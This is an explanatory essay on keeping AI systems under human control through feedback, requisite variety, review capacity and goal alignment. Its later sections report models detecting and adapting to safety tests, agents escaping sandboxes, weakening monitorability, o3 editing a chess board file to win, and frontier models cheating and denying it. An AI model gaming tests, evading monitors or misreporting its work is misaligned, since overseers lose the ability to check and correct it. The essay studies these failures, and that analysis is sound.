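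Engelland argues that the same AI would have spotted the problem at once if anyone had asked it to check the finished campaign. Breen is more doubtful, because he thinks AI lacks historical instinct. Engelland is probably right about this case, because the uprising and Park's death are among the best-known events in modern Korean history, and recognising a reference to them takes knowledge more than instinct. But the company skipped its existing legal review, which might have caught the problem, so an AI check would help only if nobody could skip it.

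The feedback that did work came from the public. People saw the promotion and complained, and the company cancelled it within hours. But it had already caused offence. A boycott followed, and payments at Starbucks Korea fell by 26.3% in a week, according to Inside Retail.

### When a model suspects a test

Developers learn how an AI system behaves partly by testing it before release, so a test is one of their sensors. It gives a misleading reading if the system recognises the test and behaves differently during it. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. The laboratories' measurements were accurate, but they were a poor guide to the cars' emissions on the road.

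An AI model can do this without being programmed to. Models learn from a great deal of text, including text about AI tests, and an artificial test often contains clues such as implausible names or tools that return odd results. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. A model that suspects a test may give the answers evaluators expect, or it may behave as it would have anyway, and a good result doesn't show which happened.

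A model that is used to tests may also mistake a real situation for an artificial one. One of Anthropic's models did this when it attacked a real company's systems and convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Teaching models to assume that everything is real would help, but it wouldn't make their behaviour in tests easier to interpret.

Feedback can also come from sensors other than tests. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in operation, and investigating incidents afterwards. Another AI model usually does the monitoring, by reading what an agent does and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from such evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

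In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had expected. These findings come from pre-release tests, so they share some of the difficulty of those tests. They are still worrying, because developers would fall back on monitoring if they could no longer trust their tests.

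Developers have some partial remedies. They can build tests from realistic data and tools, so that models have fewer clues that they are being tested. They can also monitor models during training and internal use, as OpenAI does, and compare how they behave in tests and in ordinary work. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the break-outs of summer 2026, but that the ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind.

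### Finding the broken loop

Safety engineers have a method for locating such faults before an accident. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an organisation as a structure of control loops. Directors control managers, managers control operators, and operators control machines, with information flowing back up at each level. In this model, an accident happens when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, which can occur even if no part breaks.

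The method of analysis that goes with STAMP is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). It has four steps, and the Starbucks promotion can illustrate them:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is serious public offence, and the hazard is an advertisement that mocks the dead.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who can instruct or stop whom and what information comes back. The marketing team proposes, the managers approve, and the team publishes.
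3. Look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because somebody fails to take it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or continues too long. Approving an unopened design is one example, and omitting the legal review is another.
4. Work out how each of these could come about. A manager might approve because of a mistaken belief that the lawyers have read the text, or that nobody will change it afterwards.

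The fourth step often suggests a repair. Starbucks Korea could have used software to block the publication of anything that differed from the approved version. That would have caught the late slogan, but not the date, without requiring anyone to be more attentive. An ordinary investigation focuses on who made the mistake, and it might have ended with dismissals and a training course, both of which were part of Starbucks Korea's response.

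Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted the method to AI. For each part of a simple control loop (the controller's decision rule, its model of the process, the sensors, the actuators, the delays and the process itself), they wrote prompts about how AI could make that part fail. They then applied these prompts to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. One of their main points is that a system can become dangerous even when every AI in it works exactly as its makers trained it to.

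STPA finds possible failures but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and a team will miss failures in any part of the system it leaves out of its diagram of the control structure. Many organisations would find this diagram hard to draw because staff often use AI tools that their managers don't know about. Barrett and colleagues limit their framework to a simple loop in ordinary operation. They have not yet fully dealt with systems of several AI agents, or with controllers in which people and AI decide together. They leave open whether the method would work for AI that is more capable than people.

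## How much capacity do people need to stay in control?

A control loop can work properly at every stage and still be too weak for its job. In a blizzard, a small heater may run at full power on accurate readings while the office keeps getting colder. The heater lacks *requisite variety*, the capacity to counter disturbances, which is one of Chin and colleagues' four conditions. Variety is the number of distinct states or responses that something can produce.

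### Ashby's law

The idea comes from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, which presents it as a game. One player picks a disturbance. The other, the regulator, sees it and picks a response. A table gives the outcome of every combination, and the regulator tries to allow as few different outcomes as possible.

Ashby's law assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If there are *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the regulator is then left with at least *r*/*c* outcomes. For example, twelve disturbances and three responses leave at least four outcomes.

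Any one response produces a different outcome for each disturbance, so three responses can bring at most three of the twelve disturbances to the same outcome. The twelve disturbances must therefore lead to at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes.

Suppose the morning temperature in an unheated office is a whole number of degrees from 9°C to 20°C, and the heater can add 0, 5 or 10 degrees. If the owner wants exactly 20°C, the heater works only on mornings of 10°C, 15°C and 20°C. No other three settings would do better, because each setting reaches 20°C from only one starting temperature. But if the owner accepts anything from 18°C to 22°C, the same heater works on all twelve possible mornings. By the same reasoning, *c* responses can cover at most *m* × *c* disturbances when the goal accepts *m* outcomes. People can therefore make up for a lack of capacity by accepting a wider range of outcomes.

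Ashby's slogan for the law of requisite variety, as quoted by the Cybernetics Society, was "only variety can destroy variety". He pointed out that the law does not depend on experiment. It concerns the ways one can fill in a table, so no new machine could overturn it. Anyone who applies it to people and AI still has to show that its assumption holds and that they have counted the right things.

### The law in bits

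Counting treats a disturbance that comes every day like one that comes once a century. Ashby also gave a version that takes frequency into account, using entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the disturbance fixes the response, then

*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*)

- *H*(*D*) is the uncertainty about which disturbance will come. For twelve equally likely disturbances it is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits.
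- *H*(*R*) is the variety of the responses the regulator actually uses. For three responses that it uses equally often it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A response it never uses adds nothing.
- *H*(*E*) is the uncertainty left in the outcome. Here it is at least 2 bits, which corresponds to four equally likely outcomes.

To derive this, write *H*(*R* | *D*) for the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know the disturbance. We can count the joint uncertainty of disturbance and response in either order:

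*H*(*D*) + *H*(*R* | *D*) = *H*(*R*) + *H*(*D* | *R*)

The assumption about the table becomes *H*(*E* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*), so the right-hand side is at most *H*(*R*) + *H*(*E* | *R*). That is the joint uncertainty of response and outcome, which can't exceed *H*(*R*) + *H*(*E*). Rearranging gives

*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) + *H*(*R* | *D*) − *H*(*R*)

If the disturbance determines the response, *H*(*R* | *D*) is zero and the simpler formula follows. If it doesn't, some of the regulator's variety is wasted. A manager who approves or rejects requests by tossing a coin has varied responses, but that variety does nothing to counter bad requests.

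Ashby concluded that a regulator can't remove more uncertainty than its capacity to carry information allows. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, and describing each division's manoeuvres can take a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can send him a total of 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of what he would need to counter every manoeuvre.

### What a system can do and what it will do

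Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, what a system can do, from *effective variety*, what it will do in practice. Ashby's law is about effective variety. In 2014, the Swiss air force had capable fighter jets but flew them only during business hours. When a hijacked airliner headed for Geneva early one morning, Switzerland had to rely on the French and Italians.

Capacity can also be in the wrong place or arrive too slowly. An army may have enough troops but be unable to move them to where the enemy attacks. A company that can easily answer one complaint may miss its legal deadlines if a thousand arrive together.

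A reviewer can in principle accept or reject an AI agent's work, but one who accepts everything, perhaps because of automation bias, has an effective variety, *H*(*R*), of zero. Giving such a reviewer more powers would increase their intrinsic variety but not their effective variety.

### Does the law rule out controlling something more capable?

One can use Ashby's law to argue that people could never control an AI system more capable than themselves:

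1. To keep outcomes acceptable, a controller needs enough responses to counter the disturbances.
2. A system more capable than people can produce more kinds of behaviour than people have responses for.
3. So people can't keep its effects acceptable.

The argument applies even if the AI isn't hostile. If an honest AI runs a fast-growing company and asks its human directors about every decision it is unsure of, the questions will eventually arrive faster than the directors can think about them. The directors then have to answer carelessly or let the AI decide, even though it wants them to be in charge.

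But the second step counts every kind of behaviour, although the law concerns only differences that could change whether the goal is met. A chess program can produce far more strong moves than its opponent understands, but an opponent whose goal is to finish by six o'clock needs only an off switch. Generals need much less information than Ashby's exercise implies, because most of what an enemy division does in a day doesn't affect who wins.

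A defender of the argument could answer that a sufficiently capable AI would have many ways to affect the goals people care about, including ways around the switch. That may be true, and it makes the argument much stronger. People would then need a way to close the gap between the AI's relevant variety and their own.

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied Ashby's ideas to organisations, described two ways of doing this in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). A manager can reduce the variety of demands that arrive, which Beer called attenuation, or increase the variety of responses, which he called amplification. For example, a form with ten tick boxes limits what customers can ask for, while a team of trained staff widens the range of responses a manager can give.

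Ashby compared a tortoise, whose shell protects it from many kinds of blow, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry each thrust. Like the shell, a sandbox can block many kinds of harmful action without anyone needing a separate response to each, unless an agent finds a way through, as the agents that reached Hugging Face did.

Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* treats this kind of buffering as an objection to Ashby's slogan, because buffering reduces variety without a matching response. Its example is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment although it has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

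The objection is right about the slogan, but Ashby's mathematics allows for buffering. If each outcome under a given response can come from *k* different disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls from *r*/*c* to *r*/(*kc*). With *k* = 2, twelve disturbances and three responses can leave as few as two outcomes. Ashby also described regulators that, like the bacterium, move at random until they reach a good state and then stay there. One of his examples is a golfer wandering in search of a lost ball. This works if the search does no harm, so it is reasonable for finding a good prompt for an AI system but not for finding safe settings for a power station.

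Amplification explains how Chin and colleagues' shepherd and dog can move a flock. If each of 200 sheep might stray in any of four directions, the shepherd faces 2 bits per sheep, or 400 bits in all. A shepherd who uses eight whistles equally often has only 3 bits per whistle. The dog supplies the rest by responding to individual sheep, so the law still holds for the shepherd and dog together. The dog is also faster than the shepherd and better at reading sheep, so people already control some things that are more capable than they are in the ways that matter for the job.

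People could use AI to help them supervise other AI. An agent might make 4,000 decisions a day when its supervisor can think properly about only 40. The supervisor can keep up if only 1% of the decisions matter and a second AI system reliably picks them out. If the agent's workload then doubles, the supervisor can still keep up as long as the number of important decisions stays the same. But if the second system's own goals lead it to leave out an important decision, the supervisor won't see it. Using AI this way therefore lets people supervise more work, but makes their control depend more on the goals of the system that selects what they review.

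Perfect control is also more than most people need. Ashby showed that a regulator can never be perfect if it gets information about disturbances only through their results, because keeping the results completely constant would cut off that information. A thermostat, for example, has to let the room cool slightly before it can react. Such a regulator can still use small errors to prevent large ones. People who correct an AI system after seeing what it did are in the same position, and they can do well if its early mistakes are small enough to survive. They can't rely on this if the system's first serious mistake could be irreversible.

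So the law rules out relying on an unaided person to counter everything that a faster and more varied system does, if most of what it does matters. It doesn't prove that people cannot control something more capable than themselves. Nor does it show that any other plan will work, because a regulator needs enough responses to stay in control but can still choose the wrong one.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

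AI often adds to what people can do. Someone who can't program, for example, can now get a working program. But people who hand over a task stop practising it, which matters if the AI fails or if they need the same skill to check its work.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports short online experiments that tested this. In the first, some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. These participants solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%.

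This comparison exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without the assistant and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more of its weaker members. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this and ran a larger experiment in which they tested everyone's ability beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%).

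How people used the assistant seems to matter a good deal. In the larger fractions experiment, participants who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The participants chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well beforehand. Bastani and colleagues (2025) similarly found that high-school students did worse on their own after practising maths with GPT-4, but that a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

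These experiments don't show that anyone's ability has been permanently damaged. Participants used the AI for about 15 minutes, took the test immediately afterwards, and earned nothing extra for correct answers. People who had just watched a machine solve fractions in seconds may not have felt like doing more by hand. In Chin and colleagues' terms, some of the loss may have been in what people would do rather than what they could do. A supervisor who could check an agent's work but doesn't is still a problem, but changing the incentives might fix it when more training would not.

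Researchers in medicine have run longer studies of people doing their real jobs. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined what happened at four Polish centres after doctors started using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, they looked only at 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. In these procedures, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and 22.4% of the time in the three months afterwards.

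A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But the study was retrospective and not randomised, and it compared different patients in different months, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The review found no other study that directly measured whether clinicians lost skill after using AI.

A second study has now reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward, and none of the changes was significant. For the seven less experienced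 doctors, it was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterward. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss.

The Norwegian trial was prospective and covered more procedures, so it deserves at least as much weight as the Polish study, but it could still have missed a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). These intervals overlap, though the studies measured slightly different things. Every Norwegian doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the less experienced ones may have been improving with practice, which would hide any skill they lost to the AI.

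It is reasonable to worry about deskilling but not yet to assume it. The effect probably depends on how people work with the AI. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Randazzo and colleagues in which management consultants who gave AI selected parts of a task got better at their own work, and those who worked with it throughout got better at using AI. Those who handed over the whole task, including judging the result, gained neither skill.

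Losing a skill doesn't always reduce control. Most people can't light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but they can buy matches, which make lighting fires easier. Matches differ from much of today's AI because anyone can see whether a match has lit. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas without AI can't spot the ones it misses or take over when it is unavailable.

### Klarna's difficult customers

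An organisation can lose capacity faster than any of its members lose skill, by letting people go. In 2024, the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. According to Chin and colleagues, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 agents. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while human staff took eleven on average. Klarna slowed its hiring and its workforce shrank. In 2025, after the service had got worse, especially in unusual cases, the chief executive admitted that the company had cut costs too far. Klarna began hiring people again.

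The early success and the later trouble both make sense if we count kinds of problem as well as conversations. Suppose 90% of a company's chats fall into five common kinds, such as a late refund, and the other 10% are spread over 500 rare ones. An assistant that handles only the common kinds covers 90% of the chats but only about 1% of the kinds of problem. Average speed and the share of chats resolved would both look excellent, even if a customer whose identity had been stolen got no help. If the company has also lost the staff who understood such cases, it can deal with fewer kinds of problem than before, although it answers more people.

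The case doesn't show that Klarna should have avoided AI. If Klarna's figures are right, most customers got quicker answers. The company also recovered by rehiring, so its loss of capacity was partial and temporary. Recovery would have been harder if nobody had been left to train the new staff, or if other companies had made the same cuts and people had stopped learning the job.

### More work than people can review

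Even if people's capacity stays the same, it can become inadequate when AI gives them more to deal with. The best measurements come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. It tracked 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts them.

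By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many of them as in early 2025. The number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Here is how the reviewing changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
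| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and merely signed off on the extra work. Because the total number of changes had tripled, reviewers as a group were probably commenting on more changes than before, but on a much smaller share of them. The changes had also become larger, and more of them were new features and bug fixes rather than routine maintenance, so the added work wasn't just more of the easiest kind.

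The company doesn't seem to have suffered for it so far. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and neither did quick follow-up fixes. Perhaps many of the earlier human reviews had added little, or the AI reviewers were good enough to replace them. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and can't show whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other companies may have a different experience. The study does establish that the company could not tell from its target, the number of pull requests it accepted, that people were looking at less of the code.

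Review in public projects has changed less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open-source AI repositories of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it. For the contributors whose work appeared most automated, the review rate fell below 30%. People had reviewed only about half of that group's work even before AI tools were in use, so AI can't fully explain the group's low rate.

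When an organisation accepts work from strangers, its workload can grow without its choosing. Moderators of scientific archives are overwhelmed by AI-written papers, and courts have to deal with fake evidence. Chin and colleagues connect both to Brandolini's law, the half-joking rule that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much effort as producing it. AI makes nonsense much easier to produce. If generating a plausible paper takes a minute and finding its errors takes an hour, one author can keep sixty reviewers busy.

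The archive that stopped accepting survey papers without earlier peer review was using attenuation in Beer's sense. Its moderators now have less to read, but journals and conferences still have to do the checking, and they receive AI-written submissions too. Journals and conferences could amplify their reviewers with AI, as the software company did. This would help most if the AI reviewers made different mistakes from the AI authors, because a reviewer that uses the same model as the author may overlook the author's mistakes.

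### When many people depend on the same few systems

Societies have spare capacity because their members do things differently. If one hospital's booking system fails, other hospitals can take its patients as long as their own systems still work. Relying on a few AI suppliers weakens this protection, even if every customer gets a better service.

Suppose ten clinics each lose their AI service on one day in a hundred. If each clinic uses a different, unrelated service, two or more would be down on only about one day in 230, so enough temporary staff to cover one clinic would nearly always suffice. If all ten use the same service, they are all down on one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but the temporary staff can cover only one of the ten clinics when the service fails.

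Companies rely on a small number of AI suppliers. Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. This figure leaves out much of the AI that people use, such as models that firms run on their own computers, and shares can change quickly. But it is high enough that an outage at one supplier could interrupt many businesses at once.

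A shared supplier can also cause shared mistakes while everything is running normally. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would otherwise use.

In a simplified version, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, which contains one outstanding candidate. The algorithm recognises her 80% of the time, while each firm's own interviewers recognise her 65% of the time, independently of the other firm's interviewers. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first.

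If both firms use the algorithm, whenever it misses her for the firm that chooses first, it also misses her for the other, so she gets a job 80% of the time. If both use interviewers, she goes without a job only when both teams miss her, which happens about 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35). She gets a job the other 88% of the time, although each team is worse than the algorithm.

Neither firm has a reason to go back to interviewers on its own. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 40% chance of hiring her with the algorithm and 39% with interviewers. If its rival uses interviewers, the chances are 54% with the algorithm and 44% with interviewers. But each firm does worse when both use the algorithm than when both use interviewers.

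This can happen, but it doesn't always. An algorithm that recognised her 95% of the time would do better than the two independent teams, and any given applicant might not prefer a world of fallible interviewers. But the example explains how organisations can each choose their AI sensibly and together leave everyone with less variety than they would have wanted.

Buying from different suppliers may not restore much of it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second supplier therefore protects well against an outage but less well against errors that models share. To catch those errors, an organisation needs some people, or some quite different kind of software, to look at the same cases.

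Chin and colleagues suggest copying the rules for banks that are too big to fail. After the 2008 financial crisis, international regulators began sorting the most important banks into five groups. A bank in a higher group has to hold more capital to absorb losses, and supervisors expect more of it. Regulators deliberately keep the top group empty so that banks know they would face stricter requirements if they grew into it. Similarly, an AI company's obligations would increase as more of society came to depend on it. Chin and colleagues would also support newcomers to the market, for example with money or infrastructure.

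Scaling the obligations seems right, but regulators would have to change what they require. Capital helps a bank because banks fail mostly by losing money. An AI company with plenty of money could still be unable to restore its service within hours, and money would not fix a mistake that its model makes everywhere. A better precedent is the requirement that a big bank plan for its own orderly failure. Regulators could require an AI supplier to show that its customers can move to another service within a set time, and could hold drills in which hospitals or payment firms make the move.

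## When do an AI system's goals fit those of the people it serves?

An organisation with sensible goals, good feedback and plenty of capacity can still fail because its helpers are working towards something else. Chin and colleagues define *goal alignment* as the degree to which pursuing one goal helps to achieve another. Two goals are *aligned* if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, *misaligned* if it puts the other at risk, and *irrelevant* if it makes no difference to the other.

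Suppose a restaurant's AI agent orders ingredients with the goal of never running out of anything. That goal is aligned with the owner's goal of serving every dish on the menu. It is misaligned with her goal of wasting little food if it leads the agent to order too much, and it is irrelevant to her plan to repaint the dining room.

### Goals have to fit only where they meet

Chin and colleagues argue that two parties' goals need to fit only where their activities overlap, as with the delivery company and its drivers. So people can use an AI agent safely for a narrow job without first making sure that it shares all their values, which would be much harder.

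How much an agent's goals overlap with those of the people it serves depends on what they let it do. An agent that fills a shopping basket for a restaurant owner to check affects few of her goals. If it can also spend from the business account, it affects whether she can pay her staff. The fit can also change while everyone's goals stay the same. For example, buying fish in bulk serves the restaurant well only while its freezer works.

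Because the definition is based on the effects of acting on a goal, it blurs the difference between bad aims and poor execution. Chin and colleagues accept this, and say that a helper who keeps making poor decisions can look misaligned to those above it. The distinction still matters in practice, because better information helps a well-meaning helper correct its mistakes, but it also helps one with bad aims achieve them.

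### Up, across and over time

*Vertical* misalignment is a conflict between a helper's goals and those of whoever it works for. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch authorities used software to flag high-risk applicants for childcare benefits. The authorities wanted to find fraud, but the software presumably selected people by features related to nationality and income, according to Chin and colleagues. The authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

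*Horizontal* misalignment is a conflict between parties that neither work for nor answer to each other. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times its rival's, so each round of changes multiplied both prices by almost 1.27. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. Both programs followed their rules exactly, and one of the sellers ended up asking more than $23 million.

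*Temporal* misalignment is a conflict between short-term and long-term goals. A farmer who eats the seed grain during a famine survives the winter but has nothing to plant in spring. Similarly, a coding agent can close bug reports with quick patches that make the software harder to change next year.

### Hiring an agent that is not an employee

Economists have long studied vertical misalignment as the *principal–agent problem*. A principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as an employee, whose interests differ and whose work the principal can't fully observe. The usual remedies are to watch the agent more closely or to pay for results. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying for results can backfire when the employer can measure only some parts of a job, and that a fixed wage sometimes works better. For example, teachers paid by test scores may teach less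 of what the tests leave out.

AI agents differ from employees in what they know without being told. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield pointed out that no employment contract covers every situation and people fill the gaps with custom and common sense. A worker carrying boxes across a room will walk around a vase, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. Current language models have learned a lot of general custom from human writing. They are more likely to lack local knowledge, such as which customer nearly left last year. A new employee can learn this from colleagues over lunch, but an agent that starts each task afresh will know it only if someone has written it down.

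Incentives also work differently. A firm can't usefully offer an AI agent a bonus or threaten it with dismissal. The closest equivalent is the reward a model receives in training, most of which the developer gives before the firm uses the model. On the other hand, an AI agent doesn't need an income and has no obvious reason to pad its expenses. A firm can also try it on a thousand practice tasks before trusting it with a real one, but every copy will share any bad habit it has.

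Unlike an employee who cheats an employer, an AI agent cannot lose a job, pay damages or go to prison, so someone else has to bear the consequences of what it does.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline did not in fact allow claims after travel, and it refused to refund the difference.

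Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, found that the airline had negligently misled him, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Its decisions don't bind other courts, and it awarded compensation for a misleading statement rather than treating the chatbot's answer as a contract. Still, a firm would be unwise to expect a court to excuse it from responsibility for what its chatbot tells customers.

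Chin and colleagues treat the case as misalignment because the chatbot presumably optimised for appearing helpful. That is a guess, and the chatbot may simply have made a mistake about the policy. Either way, the airline couldn't rely on it to apply the airline's policy on who gets a discount.

An airline could prevent such errors by restricting its chatbot to quoting the policy, but the chatbot then couldn't help a mourner whose situation the policy doesn't cover. Rules that keep a helper aligned usually also reduce the variety of its responses, a trade-off that Chin and colleagues discuss at length.

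### When the measure is not the goal

People often can't measure what they want, so they measure something that usually goes with it. Such a proxy can work well until somebody tries hard to raise it.

The American bank Wells Fargo wanted customers to rely on it for more of their banking, and measured this by counting how many of its products each customer had. It set demanding sales targets that rewarded staff for opening accounts whether or not customers wanted them, and many staff met the targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. By September 2016, when the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties, it had dismissed about 5,300 employees. In 2020 it paid another $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

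The same thing happens in AI training, where it is called *reward hacking*. The US standards agency NIST uses the term when a model settles on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a test in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly, but it hacked the test environment in 88% of its runs, sometimes by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its runs.

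The models did pursue the goal in their instructions, though hardly in the way anyone would mean by winning at chess. The test also left honest play no chance of success, which matters a good deal. Suppose an agent cheats on a quarter of the tasks it can't solve, and the cheats always pass the check:

- On easy tasks it solves 80% honestly and cheats on 5%, so about 6% of its passes are false.
- On hard tasks it solves 10% honestly and cheats on 22.5%, so about 69% of its passes are false.

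The agent is equally willing to cheat on easy and hard tasks. But a pass is much weaker evidence of good work on hard tasks, which people are also least able to check themselves.

Asking the agent what it did may not help either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

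### How often do current agents cheat?

The best public comparison of how often AI models cheat is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the testers ran each variant five times. They counted three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Here are some of the results:

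| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, which shows that heavy cheating is not inevitable in capable agents. Smaller gaps are less conclusive. For example, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could easily be luck.

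An average cheating rate of about 4% could come from an agent that cheats occasionally in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. The second agent would be a serious problem for a firm whose work resembles that one scenario. Faisal reports that the company publishes results for each environment, which would help a firm check for this.

The rates also don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, but a test of cheating has to offer a way to cheat, and many real tasks don't. Models that recognise a test may behave better during it. The rates give little information about how much damage the cheating would do, or about other faults. Google's newest models, for example, were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Gray Swan also sells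 private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

Cheating is hard to detect. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This method reliably counts how often agents use the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

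An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although they rarely did so when working alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems with an empty record of teammates' work, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. A firm whose agents share a workspace should therefore probably delete cheats from it, rather than just mark them as rejected.

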